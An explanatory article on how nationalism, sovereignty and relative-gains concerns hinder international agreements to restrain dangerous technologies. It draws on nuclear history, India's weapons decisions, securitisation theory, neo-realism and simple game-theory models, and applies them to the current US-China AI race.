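# Nationalism and sovereignty as obstacles to international coordination on powerful technology

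## Nationalism, sovereignty and the problem of coordination

Governments sometimes fail to agree on limits to a dangerous technology even when each would prefer that everybody hold back rather than everybody race. The best-known historical case is atomic energy, where the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on international control in 1946 and failed. The current case is artificial intelligence (AI). A common explanation is that nationalism and attachment to sovereignty lead leaders and citizens to reject agreements that would make them safer, because they do not want foreigners inspecting, judging or outranking their country. Other explanations do not involve national feeling.

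AI shows how wide the gap can be between wanting restraint and achieving it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called pacing the technology "in everyone's interest". The signatories said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, and American officials feared that a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead. The two governments have since taken two steps towards cooperation, neither of which limits what either country may build. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the US Treasury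 Secretary described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The main terms

Nationalism is the belief that one's nation deserves special loyalty and should govern itself, often joined to pride in its standing against others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* breaks the belief into three claims: nations are real and valuable, people owe their compatriots duties they do not owe to everyone, and nations have a claim to self-determination. Patriotism is loyalty to one's country and a disposition to take pride in it. The two overlap a good deal, but they part over self-rule. A patriot can consistently think that outsiders should govern the country so long as they govern it well, and a nationalist cannot. So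 a foreign inspector with the power to close a laboratory offends the nationalist's beliefs directly, whereas the patriot may first ask whether the country comes out ahead. (Everyday speech often reserves "patriotism" for the decent version of the feeling and "nationalism" for the ugly one. The encyclopedia entry rejects that usage, since either can be moderate or aggressive.)

Sovereignty is a state's recognised right to the final say within its territory, free of outside authority it has not accepted. Internal sovereignty is the state's supremacy over every other authority inside its borders, and external sovereignty is its immunity from outside interference. External sovereignty depends on recognition by other states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* compares to a no-trespassing law. It also produces what international relations scholars call anarchy, because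 if every state has the final say at home, no authority stands above them all to enforce their promises. The term refers to this missing authority rather than to disorder, and states under anarchy regularly trade, form alliances and sign treaties.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines the newer phrase "AI sovereignty" as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. A country that relies on imported chips and rented foreign models has little AI sovereignty, even if its legal sovereignty is intact.

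Even the legal idea of sovereignty has parts that can conflict. In 1919 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge campaigned to keep the United States out of the League of Nations. *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017), a book on American arguments about sovereignty, divides that dispute into questions of authority, autonomy and influence, or roughly who has the final say, how freely the country can act, and how far it can shape its own fate. A government that accepts binding limits on its AI laboratories gives up some autonomy, but it also gains new influence over a rival's laboratories if the rival accepts the same limits.

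A sovereignty cost is what a state gives up, or feels it gives up, when outsiders may inspect, judge or decide matters on its territory. Some scholars define the term more broadly or more narrowly. In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, Hathaway (2007) traces it to the 1990s and criticises a broad definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, which counts even a difference in outcome on some issue as a cost. She notes that, taken literally, this would mean every effective treaty has a sovereignty cost. She prefers to focus on losses of autonomy, and under that approach an agreement that gives no authority to an international body has little or no sovereignty cost.

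Governments sometimes prefer institutions that limit their sovereignty more. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, found that states moving towards democracy tend to join the human rights institutions that constrain them more, because the constraint helps lock in liberal policies. Governments may also accept strict limits to avoid a serious danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the acceptance of nuclear inspections to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war, without which governments might have thought the inspections too expensive or an affront to sovereignty.

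### Pride, political fear and self-rule

"Nationalism" in arguments about treaties usually covers three separate motives, and they call for different remedies.

People's pride in their country's standing depends on how it compares with other countries. The philosopher John Stuart Mill counted "collective pride and humiliation" over shared past events among the sources of national feeling. People who take pride in their country's technological lead may dislike a treaty that freezes or shares that lead, even if it involves no foreign inspections. Giving every country equal terms does not help much, because these people object to the equality itself.

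A leader can fear looking unpatriotic without feeling any pride. Hathaway recalls the political scientist Robert Putnam's description of diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a government bargains abroad while groups at home press it. A president may privately favour a treaty but reject it because opponents would call it surrender. Conceding something to those opponents on another matter might be enough to change the decision.

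People who are attached to self-rule object to being governed from outside, and they may still object when the terms are fair, popular and good for their country's prestige. The legal scholars whom Hathaway discusses as "New Sovereigntists" argue that international bodies take decisions away from the institutions that citizens control. People who hold this view might be satisfied by a change in who decides, such as having inspectors who report findings but cannot issue orders.

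### A worked example

Suppose two rival states must each choose between restraint and racing to develop a dangerous technology. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

The numbers are invented, but Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranked the outcomes of an arms competition in the same order, with mutual disarmament best and being disarmed among armed rivals worst. He also showed that officials make such rankings. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It judged that Britain would gain if it built alone, would be much worse off if Russia built alone, and would have spent a good deal of money for nothing if both built. The army favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side would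 build.

Ranking a mutual race so low assumes that the race endangers the racers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to think this is true of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks: at most one side can win, and humanity could lose control of the AI. In formal models, the danger also has to be large enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that share a risk of disaster when their technology outruns safety work. They found that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. They suggested that the results might carry over to the United States and China.

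The numbers above describe that middle case, which game theorists call a stag hunt after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A state does best to restrain if it expects its rival to restrain, since 3 beats 2, and to race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to restrain. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 1 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

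We now subtract a sovereignty penalty, *n*, whenever a state restrains itself, regardless of what its rival does. The penalty represents inspections, foreign rulings, wounded pride or trouble at the next election.

| What a state receives | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1.5 | *n* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

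While *n* is below 1, the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust it requires rises from one half to (1 + *n*)/2. When *n* is 0.5, for example, a state must be at least 75% confident that its rival will show restraint. National feeling can thus undermine an agreement even when every state still prefers mutual restraint to racing.

When *n* is between 1 and 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If *n* is 1.5, a state facing a restrained rival gets 2 by racing and 1.5 by restraining, and a state facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and −1.5 by restraining. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 1.5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor offers two suspects terms under which each does better by confessing, although both would do better if both stayed silent. The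 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

If states in this position choose only once, trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint still does best by racing. Restraint can last if they choose repeatedly. If each state restrains until the other races and then races permanently, restraint holds as long as each values the next round at least *n* − 1 times as much as the present one, or half as much when *n* = 1.5. But there may be no next round if one state can win the race outright. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that a state with a decisive lead could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

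One reluctant state is enough to make both states race. If the first state has a cost of 1.5 and the second has a cost of 0, the first will race whatever the second does. The second knows this and races too, although mutual restraint would have given the first 1.5 and the second 3.

When *n* is above 2, both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Whether an agreement would still be welfare-improving, meaning that it would leave every party better off than having no agreement, depends on whether pride counts as welfare. Payoffs in game theory can stand for any goals, so if *n* measures something people really value, the two governments have made no mistake by racing. If only safety and prosperity count, the agreement is still worth 3 to each side, compared with 1 for racing, and national feeling is blocking it. When *n* comes from a leader's private fear of losing office, citizens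 have little reason to deduct it from their own welfare, but their own wish to govern themselves is much harder to leave out.

National feeling can affect the payoff for restraining alone as well as *n*, since Jervis calls loss of sovereignty the ultimate cost of being exploited. If that payoff falls from 0 to −2 while *n* is zero, a state again needs 75% confidence before it will restrain, but the game remains a stag hunt however far the payoff falls. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how fear of losing sovereignty could speed up a race. Governments that see this loss as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only possible and distant, may act to prevent the loss that seems certain.

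Two-by-two games leave out a great deal, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Governments can also change the payoffs, and Oye (1985) discusses strategies for doing so in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The example is best used to distinguish different claims about national feeling, and it provides no estimate of *n* in a real negotiation.

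### Testing whether national feeling matters

National feeling is a separate obstacle only if more of it makes agreement less likely when security stakes and verification stay the same. Verification means the methods, such as inspections, sensors and satellites, that parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. In the example, testing this means raising *n* without changing the dangers of the race or the chance of catching a cheat.

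National feeling tends to be strong between rivals that also have good reasons to fear each other, so a government that refuses to cooperate and makes patriotic speeches about it might have refused anyway. Officials can also cite sovereignty to keep inspectors away from a secret weapons programme, so the reason a government gives for refusing is weak evidence of why it refused.

As Jervis points out, leaders respond to the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability. Nationalism may itself make a rival look more menacing. If so, a study that held perceived threat constant would remove part of the effect being studied. It should instead hold constant the actual stakes, such as the rival's capabilities and what it could do with a lead.

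There are four competing views on why states refuse such agreements and whether they are right to refuse. Those who blame nationalism hold that pride, political fear and attachment to self-rule block agreements that would benefit every party. Neo-realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power, reply that refusal is rational, because a rival may gain more from the deal and because one state's precautions threaten another. Others think the main obstacle is the difficulty of verifying compliance. Because the parties do not trust each other, the plan for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on verification. Defenders of sovereignty hold that self-rule is worth protecting, so a government may be right to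 reject an intrusive treaty.

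## The case that nationalism blocks agreements everyone would gain from

Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American bomb project, was among the first to blame sovereignty for the danger the bomb created. He made the case in a late 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article that the journalist Raymond Swing ghostwrote. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he thought war was inevitable as long as powerful nations remained sovereign, and he wanted the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government.

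Two years later, Einstein explained the reasoning in *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), an open letter republished by The Mahurangi Magazine. He argued that because no authority stands above states, responsible leaders have to act as though war will come, and every precaution they take adds to the general fear and makes war more likely. He thought governments would give treaties only lip service as long as they considered atomic energy vital to national security, so they could not fully agree on controlling it until they modified the traditional concept of sovereignty. If the Soviet Union stayed out of a world government, he wanted the other countries to form a partial one, covering at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial areas and open to the Soviets on equal terms.

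A neo-realist could have written much of this. Einstein even thought the two superpowers would have clashed in much the same way if both had been capitalist or both communist. Unlike neo-realists, he treated sovereignty as an idea that citizens could decide to give up.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) added a psychological argument. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote the text and published it a few months after Einstein's death (National WWII Museum, *Standing against "Universal Death"*). He and his co-signatories expected the abolition of war to demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But they thought the word "mankind" might do more to keep people from understanding their situation, because it feels so vague and abstract that people hardly imagine that they and their own grandchildren are in danger. One signatory, the French physicist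 and Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, insisted on a footnote saying that all must agree to the limitations and that these must serve the interests of all.

These eminent people offered diagnoses without testing them. National feeling can block an agreement only if it influences a government's decision, and later scholars have described several ways it can do so.

### National rank

Some technologies become marks of a country's standing. A government that signs a treaty to give one up, or never to build it, then appears to accept a lower standing, even if the treaty makes its people safer.

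The political scientist Scott Sagan set out the best-known version of this argument in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). He challenged the prevailing "security model", in which states build the bomb to counter foreign threats. That model does not easily explain countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, which, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) notes in discussing the article, are in dangerous regions yet have not sought the bomb or have stopped seeking it. Sagan offered two other models. In one, the weapons serve the interests of politicians and bureaucracies at home. In the other, the norms model, building or renouncing the bomb symbolises a state's modernity and identity. What the bomb symbolises can change, so prestige does not always favour building it. France tested a bomb in 1960 partly to recover its standing as a great power. By the time Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its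 soil in the 1990s, renouncing them was a way to look like a respectable European state.

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, looks for the motive in individual leaders. He points out that dozens of states have long been able to build nuclear weapons, but only a few have done so. This is hard to reconcile with the realist position, which his *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* describes as the view that the bomb is so valuable that only strict controls on supply can stop nearly every state from getting one. He compared leaders from France, Australia, Argentina and India in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, and found that those with definite nuclear ambitions shared a picture of their nation that he calls "oppositional nationalist". They saw their nation as naturally at odds with an external enemy, and as naturally that enemy's equal or superior. The enmity produces fear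 and the sense of superiority produces pride, a combination he regards as explosive.

Writers on prestige cite India more than any other case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserved the status of nuclear-weapon state for the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967 and required every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Indian governments called this discriminatory and refused to sign. India exploded a device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and did not test again until May 1998, when a new government under Atal Behari Vajpayee, a Hindu nationalist, set off five explosions and declared India a nuclear weapons state.

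Hymans (2009), in *We have a big bomb now*, attributes the change mainly to Vajpayee, whose nationalism was directed against Pakistan. The secularist leaders before him had been "sportsmanlike" nationalists, who cared about India's place in the wider world but did not define the country by an enemy. In a commentary for Smith College, Hymans reports that Vajpayee told his men within weeks of taking office that there was "no need for much thought". On this account, pride without enmity was enough to keep India out of the treaty for three decades, but India became an open nuclear power only when pride was combined with fear.

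Concern about national rank can therefore block a treaty whether its terms are equal or unequal. Equal terms offend people who are proud of their country's lead, while people in lower-ranked countries take offense at unequal terms and may refuse to have their lower rank written into a treaty.

### The charge of helping the enemy

Any treaty that benefits both sides also benefits the enemy, so opponents of restraint can always accuse its supporters of helping the enemy, and the accusation will be partly true. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission listed this opposition in its charges against him, alongside his past Communist associations, and in 1954 it revoked his security clearance.

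Leaders take a greater political risk by signing a treaty than by refusing to sign. A leader who signs and then catches the rival cheating has suffered a visible defeat. Refusing makes a disaster slightly more likely, but the leader may leave office long before it happens.

This fear does not have to be large to change the game in the worked example above. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 6 and expects that agreeing to restraint will raise the chance of losing office by 25 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, which is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the treaty leaves citizens no worse off. If the accusation damages a leader only when the rival cheats, the penalty falls only on a leader who restrains alone, and the game remains a stag hunt.

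The fear can also spread from one government to another. When a president gives a speech to avoid looking weak at home, hawks in the rival country can quote it as proof of hostile intent. They could use Washington's talk of an AI "race" in the same way.

Political fear, unlike wounded pride, leaves some nationalists freer to sign agreements than their opponents, because a leader with a long record of hostility to the enemy is hard to accuse of disloyalty. Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, yet in 1972 his government joined the Soviet Union in signing a treaty limiting missile defences and the Biological Weapons Convention. Such cases are evidence against the claim that pride blocks treaties, but are consistent with the claim that political fear does. Survey experiments and past fights over ratification give a better idea of how large the political penalty for signing usually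 is.

### Self-rule without a price

The penalty *n* in the worked example is finite, so a large enough danger can outweigh it. Even when *n* is 2.5, a state would prefer mutual restraint if the race became so dangerous that its value to the state fell from 1 to below 0.5.

Some people would not give up the final say over their own country for any gain in safety. More evidence of danger does not change their minds, and offering them compensation may make them more opposed, since it implies that their independence is for sale.

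Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that nuclear powers pursue ontological security, meaning a state's ability to keep a consistent sense of what it is, even when doing so contradicts their national security. People who have come to think of their country as a nuclear power feel that disarmament threatens its identity, and telling them that the weapons endanger the country does not address that feeling.

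Unconditional refusals are hard to tell apart from bargaining, because a government that calls its sovereignty non-negotiable may be holding out for better terms. India had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for forty years when, in 2008, it agreed to admit international inspectors to many of its civilian reactors in return for access to nuclear trade. It kept its weapons and still did not sign the treaty. Its refusal was conditional, at least for civilian reactors, and it seems to have agreed partly because the terms no longer treated it as a second-class power.

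### National danger and danger to humanity

Governments respond to dangers as people describe them, and people can describe the same technology in more than one way. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how an issue becomes a matter of security. Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something valuable (the "referent object") and demands measures outside normal politics. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, it will tolerate measures it would otherwise reject, such as secrecy, conscription or war. Otherwise, the issue stays in normal politics, however large the danger is.

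The referent object, meaning the thing said to be under threat, is usually a nation. Macrosecuritisation means persuading audiences that something threatens all of humanity and calls for extraordinary measures. (Buzan and Wæver, who introduced the term, also used it for other appeals above the national level, such as those of the Cold War.) Presenting something as a threat to a nation leads to very different policies from presenting it as a threat to humanity, as the atomic bomb illustrates.

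| | A story of national danger | A story of danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What has to survive | The nation | Humanity |
| What threatens it | A rival with more or better bombs | The bomb, whoever owns it |
| What to do | Build faster, keep secrets, deter | Agree on limits, admit inspectors |
| What the rival is | An enemy | A partner nobody can do without |

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, put this contest at the centre of his explanation of why great powers fail to deal with threats to everyone. He had already warned, in *Existential Security* (2020), that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

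According to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, the great powers decide the outcome because no world body has the authority to speak for humanity or the means to protect it. When a narrative of danger to humanity prevails among them, they may reach a consensus on extraordinary action. They put their own power first when a narrative of national danger prevails, which leads to what Sears called macrosecuritisation failure. He proposed three influences on which narrative prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the sway that the people who define threats have over audiences at home, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threats. He concluded that in cases of failure, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

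Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 to the time of writing. He also compared a wider set of cases, and *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, gives the results. The great powers came to agree that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter were existential threats that required extraordinary action. They reached no such agreement on climate change, AI, biodiversity loss, international control of atomic energy or a ban on nuclear weapons.

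The successes suggest that rivalry between great powers does not always defeat the wider story. The United States and the Soviet Union were deep in the Cold War when they agreed to give up biological weapons. But Belfield doubts that the Convention belongs among the successes, since the Soviets cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. A shared story may be enough to get states to sign a treaty but not to make them obey it. Belfield would also have pressed Sears on the limits on missile defence, which he offers as an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

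A second difficulty is that scholars usually judge which story prevailed by what leaders said and did. If they count the building of bombs as a sign that the national story won, they cannot also use that victory to explain the building. Testing the theory requires evidence of how leaders saw the danger before they chose. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall's summary of 2026 research that builds on Sears, stresses that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat at all. The theory is also not purely about national feeling, since one of Sears's three influences, the stability of the distribution of power, is the sort of thing neo-realists study.

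Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, think the problem goes deeper than the choice between two stories. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that time will go on indefinitely. Warning that a weapon may end humanity implies that human history may have an end date, so anyone who presses the warning hard ends up challenging the system itself. Policymakers who work within that system tend to "eternalise" the threat, meaning they come to see it as something humanity can live with for good. Uchaev and Kvartalnov found this pattern in the 1940s talks on atomic energy and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. If they are right, even officials without strong patriotic feelings would tend to play down the danger. Uchaev and Kvartalnov also hold that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has ever succeeded,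 whereas Sears counted non-proliferation as a success, so the number of successes depends a good deal on how one divides up the issues.

Officials also have a reason to frame threats as national rather than global. Vuori observes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that talk of national security usually brings the state more resources and legitimacy, while talk of global security can undermine its sovereignty. The people best placed to declare an emergency for humanity are thus often those whose authority such a declaration would reduce. They may also distrust the motives of whoever declares one, since a state that claims to speak for the world is bidding for a leading position. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise the same worry about Sears's programme in *Existential security*, asking whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

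The two accounts can be compatible, however. Lewis-Jones argues that the cause of human survival will fail unless governments present it as part of their own national security, and a nuclear war would destroy the nations that fought it. His argument suggests a more modest remedy than Einstein's. Advocates of a treaty could appeal to citizens' national loyalty if they could persuade them that the technology threatens their nation more than its rival does.

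### Rival readings of India

A sceptic can accept most of this and still argue that security concerns had already settled the choices attributed to nationalism. In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago (2025) compared several countries' decisions to pursue or abandon the bomb and concluded that neither of Sagan's alternatives, domestic politics and norms, can replace the security model. He found that both play a significant role, but that underlying security considerations influence them.

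India's history offers considerable support for this objection. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Pakistan, which had fought several wars with India, built up a nuclear capability and test-fired a new long-range missile in April 1998, a month before the Indian tests. Vajpayee cited both neighbours in a letter to President Clinton justifying the tests. Diplomacy was also narrowing India's options. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests had opened for signature in 1996. A prime minister who felt only ordinary caution toward Pakistan might have decided that it was time to test.

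Supporters of the nationalist reading reply that most of these threats were old. If China's bomb made an Indian one necessary, it is odd that India waited ten years before its first explosion and another 24 before the next. The main change by May 1998 was in the government, and Inder Kumar Gujral, the prime minister whom Vajpayee replaced, said that there had been no security threat when he stepped down.

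An earlier episode complicates Hymans's account. In 1995 P. V. Narasimha Rao, a prime minister from the secularist Congress party, was preparing a test but held back after the United States spotted the preparations by satellite and protested. So a leader from the tradition that Hymans calls sportsmanlike came close to doing what Vajpayee did. Most likely, security concerns explain why India kept the means to build a bomb, and Vajpayee's outlook helps explain why it tested when it did, and so openly.

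This pride may also have belonged mostly to a small group. In a doctoral thesis on India's nuclear policy, Frey treats status-seeking as a national interest in its own right and pays particular attention to how military, political and scientific strategists perceived the bomb. Ordinary voters seem to have paid less attention. In a 1999 survey by the Delhi-based Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, over half of the respondents had not heard of the previous year's nuclear tests.

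Even on the nationalist reading, India's case shows that national feeling can affect decisions about weapons but leaves open whether it can block a treaty from which every party would gain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not offer India and China mutual restraint, because China would have kept its nuclear arsenal while India renounced one. Joining on those terms might not have left India better off.

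Evidence against the view would come from governments that faced similar rivals and similar treaties under very different leaders. If their decisions depended on the rival's strength and the chance of detecting cheating, and did not change when an oppositional nationalist replaced a sportsmanlike one, national feeling would explain little. Even stronger evidence would be leaders who regularly rejected limits they could verify, although they took no pride in the weapon, had nothing to fear from accusations of disloyalty and believed the weapon endangered everyone.

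## The neo-realist case that refusing to cooperate is rational

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neo-realism, wanted to explain why very different governments in similar positions so often behave alike. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) therefore sets aside the characteristics of individual states, including their leaders, ideologies and forms of government, and considers only anarchy and the distribution of power.

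### From anarchy to refusal

Mearsheimer, the best-known neo-realist since Waltz, starts from five assumptions in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). No authority stands above states. Every state has some ability to hurt the others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may be friendly one year and hostile the next. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to do so, although they sometimes miscalculate because rivals have reason to hide their strength and aims. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, and survival is a defensive goal, but together they can give states reason to act aggressively.

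A state cheated by a treaty partner can rely only on its own strength and whatever allies choose to help, whereas a company cheated by a supplier can go to court. Waltz called the state's condition self-help. A state in this condition cannot treat a serious loss as a temporary setback, because it may not survive to recover. For such a state, as Waltz put it in a phrase quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "security is the highest end".

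Two worries then discourage states from making agreements, the first being that the other side will cheat. A state that is cheated in trade loses some money and can stop dealing with that partner. Military agreements carry what Mearsheimer, borrowing the phrase, calls a "special peril of defection", because new weapons can shift the balance of power so quickly that the cheat wins a decisive victory before the other side catches up.

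The other worry is about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. Waltz wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?", since the partner may later use its larger share against them. Inspectors can reassure a state about cheating, but they can't remove this worry, because an agreement can strengthen its rival even when both sides fully comply.

Mearsheimer has not softened his position. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), his survey of great-power competition since 1800, he writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", as quoted in India's World's summary of the book.

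Neo-realists expect that officials of two rival states would refuse the same treaties as nationalists even if they took no pride in their country's rank and did not fear looking disloyal. The two states would still have the same weapons and be just as unsure of each other, and nobody would enforce their promises.

The neo-realist argument leaves room for a good deal of cooperation. Mearsheimer grants that rivals make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and address their worries about cheating, and he counts the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements among them. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it overstates how often rivals restrain themselves by choice.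 Even so, there are too many agreements to fit a theory that states never cooperate over weapons, and neo-realists need to explain which agreements states accept.

Neo-realists accept that nationalism is a strong force. In *The Great Delusion* (2018), Mearsheimer calls it the most powerful political ideology in the world, and in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he treated it as one of three core "isms" behind American foreign policy, along with liberalism and realism. He argues that nations want their own states because a state can protect them, and that governments encourage nationalism because it produces citizens who will fight. But his explanation of why rivals turn down treaties does not depend on nationalism.

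Attachment to self-rule is harder to take out of the theory than pride or political fear. Mearsheimer assumes that states want to survive, by which he means keep their sovereignty. He could reply that a state guards its sovereignty because it cannot protect itself without it. But some peoples might be safer under foreign inspection and refuse it anyway, and Mearsheimer assumes that attachment without explaining it.

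### The arithmetic of relative gains

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, wrote the concern for relative gains into a formula for the value *U* that a state places on an agreement:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If *k* is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

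Suppose an agreement gives a state 5 and its rival 8. The gap is 3, so the state values the agreement at *U* = 5 − 3*k*, where *k* is the weight it puts on the gap. When *k* is 1, the agreement is worth 2 and the state accepts it. When *k* is 2, the agreement is worth −1, and the state gives up a gain of 5 to deny its rival a gain of 8. The state refuses whenever *k* exceeds 5/3. The rival values the agreement at 8 + 3*k*, because the gap favors it. If the two can divide the gains differently, the rival can hand over 1.5, leaving each with 6.5. Concern about relative gains therefore blocks agreements mainly when states cannot divide the benefits or cannot measure them.

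Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts the basic tenets of realism but criticizes Grieco's formula. Grieco wrote that a state will avoid an agreement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gain would be large. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, then *U* is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, and the state should accept. The formula thus allows for more cooperation than Grieco's description of it does.

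Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for dangerous technology, is that Grieco neglected what happens to the state without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself, because the alternative is worse. If failing to agree in the example above leaves both sides at −2 instead of 0, the state refuses only when 5 − 3*k* is below −2, that is, when *k* exceeds 7/3. A neo-realist state should therefore accept more lopsided agreements when a race poses more danger to everyone in it.

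Grieco's formula can also replace the sovereignty penalty *n* in the stag hunt from the worked example:

| What a state receives | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

When *k* is 0.25, a state needs 75% confidence in its rival before it will restrain itself. When *k* exceeds 0.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. The penalty *n* had the same effects at 0.5 and above 1. In this game, a sensitivity of *k* always leads to the same choices as a penalty of twice that size, so an observer who saw only the racing could not tell which had caused it.

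The two differ in whether states want the agreement itself. Mutual restraint is worth 3 and a mutual race is worth 1 however high *k* is, because neither leaves a gap between the states. Evenly matched neo-realist states would therefore always want an equal treaty if they could trust each other to keep it, while states with a sovereignty penalty above 2 would not want it even then.

Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, the issue is security, the state's power is declining, or states can easily convert gains in one field into capabilities in another.

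Convertibility is the main reason to expect a high *k* for powerful technology. If two countries share a fishing ground and one catches more fish, the gap does little to threaten the other's survival. A lead in uranium enrichment is more threatening because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. AI may be even more convertible, because the same chips and models can be used for banking, military logistics or finding weaknesses in foreign networks. The Washington think tank CSIS describes great-power strategy in *AI and Grand Strategy* as increasingly a matter of innovating in AI and adopting it at scale. Some formal models of an AI race assume that the winner takes everything.

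### Replies that keep the realist assumptions

Several scholars have accepted anarchy, uncertainty and self-interest but reached more hopeful conclusions. Jervis did so by asking how severe the security dilemma is. In this dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. British ministers thought it could not alarm Germany, since no naval victory would bring them closer to Berlin, but the Germans knew the same navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

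How badly the dilemma bites depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis combined the two questions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for defence and attack look alike | Doubly dangerous: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | A security dilemma, but states may find arms levels that leave both secure |
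| Weapons for defence and attack look different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

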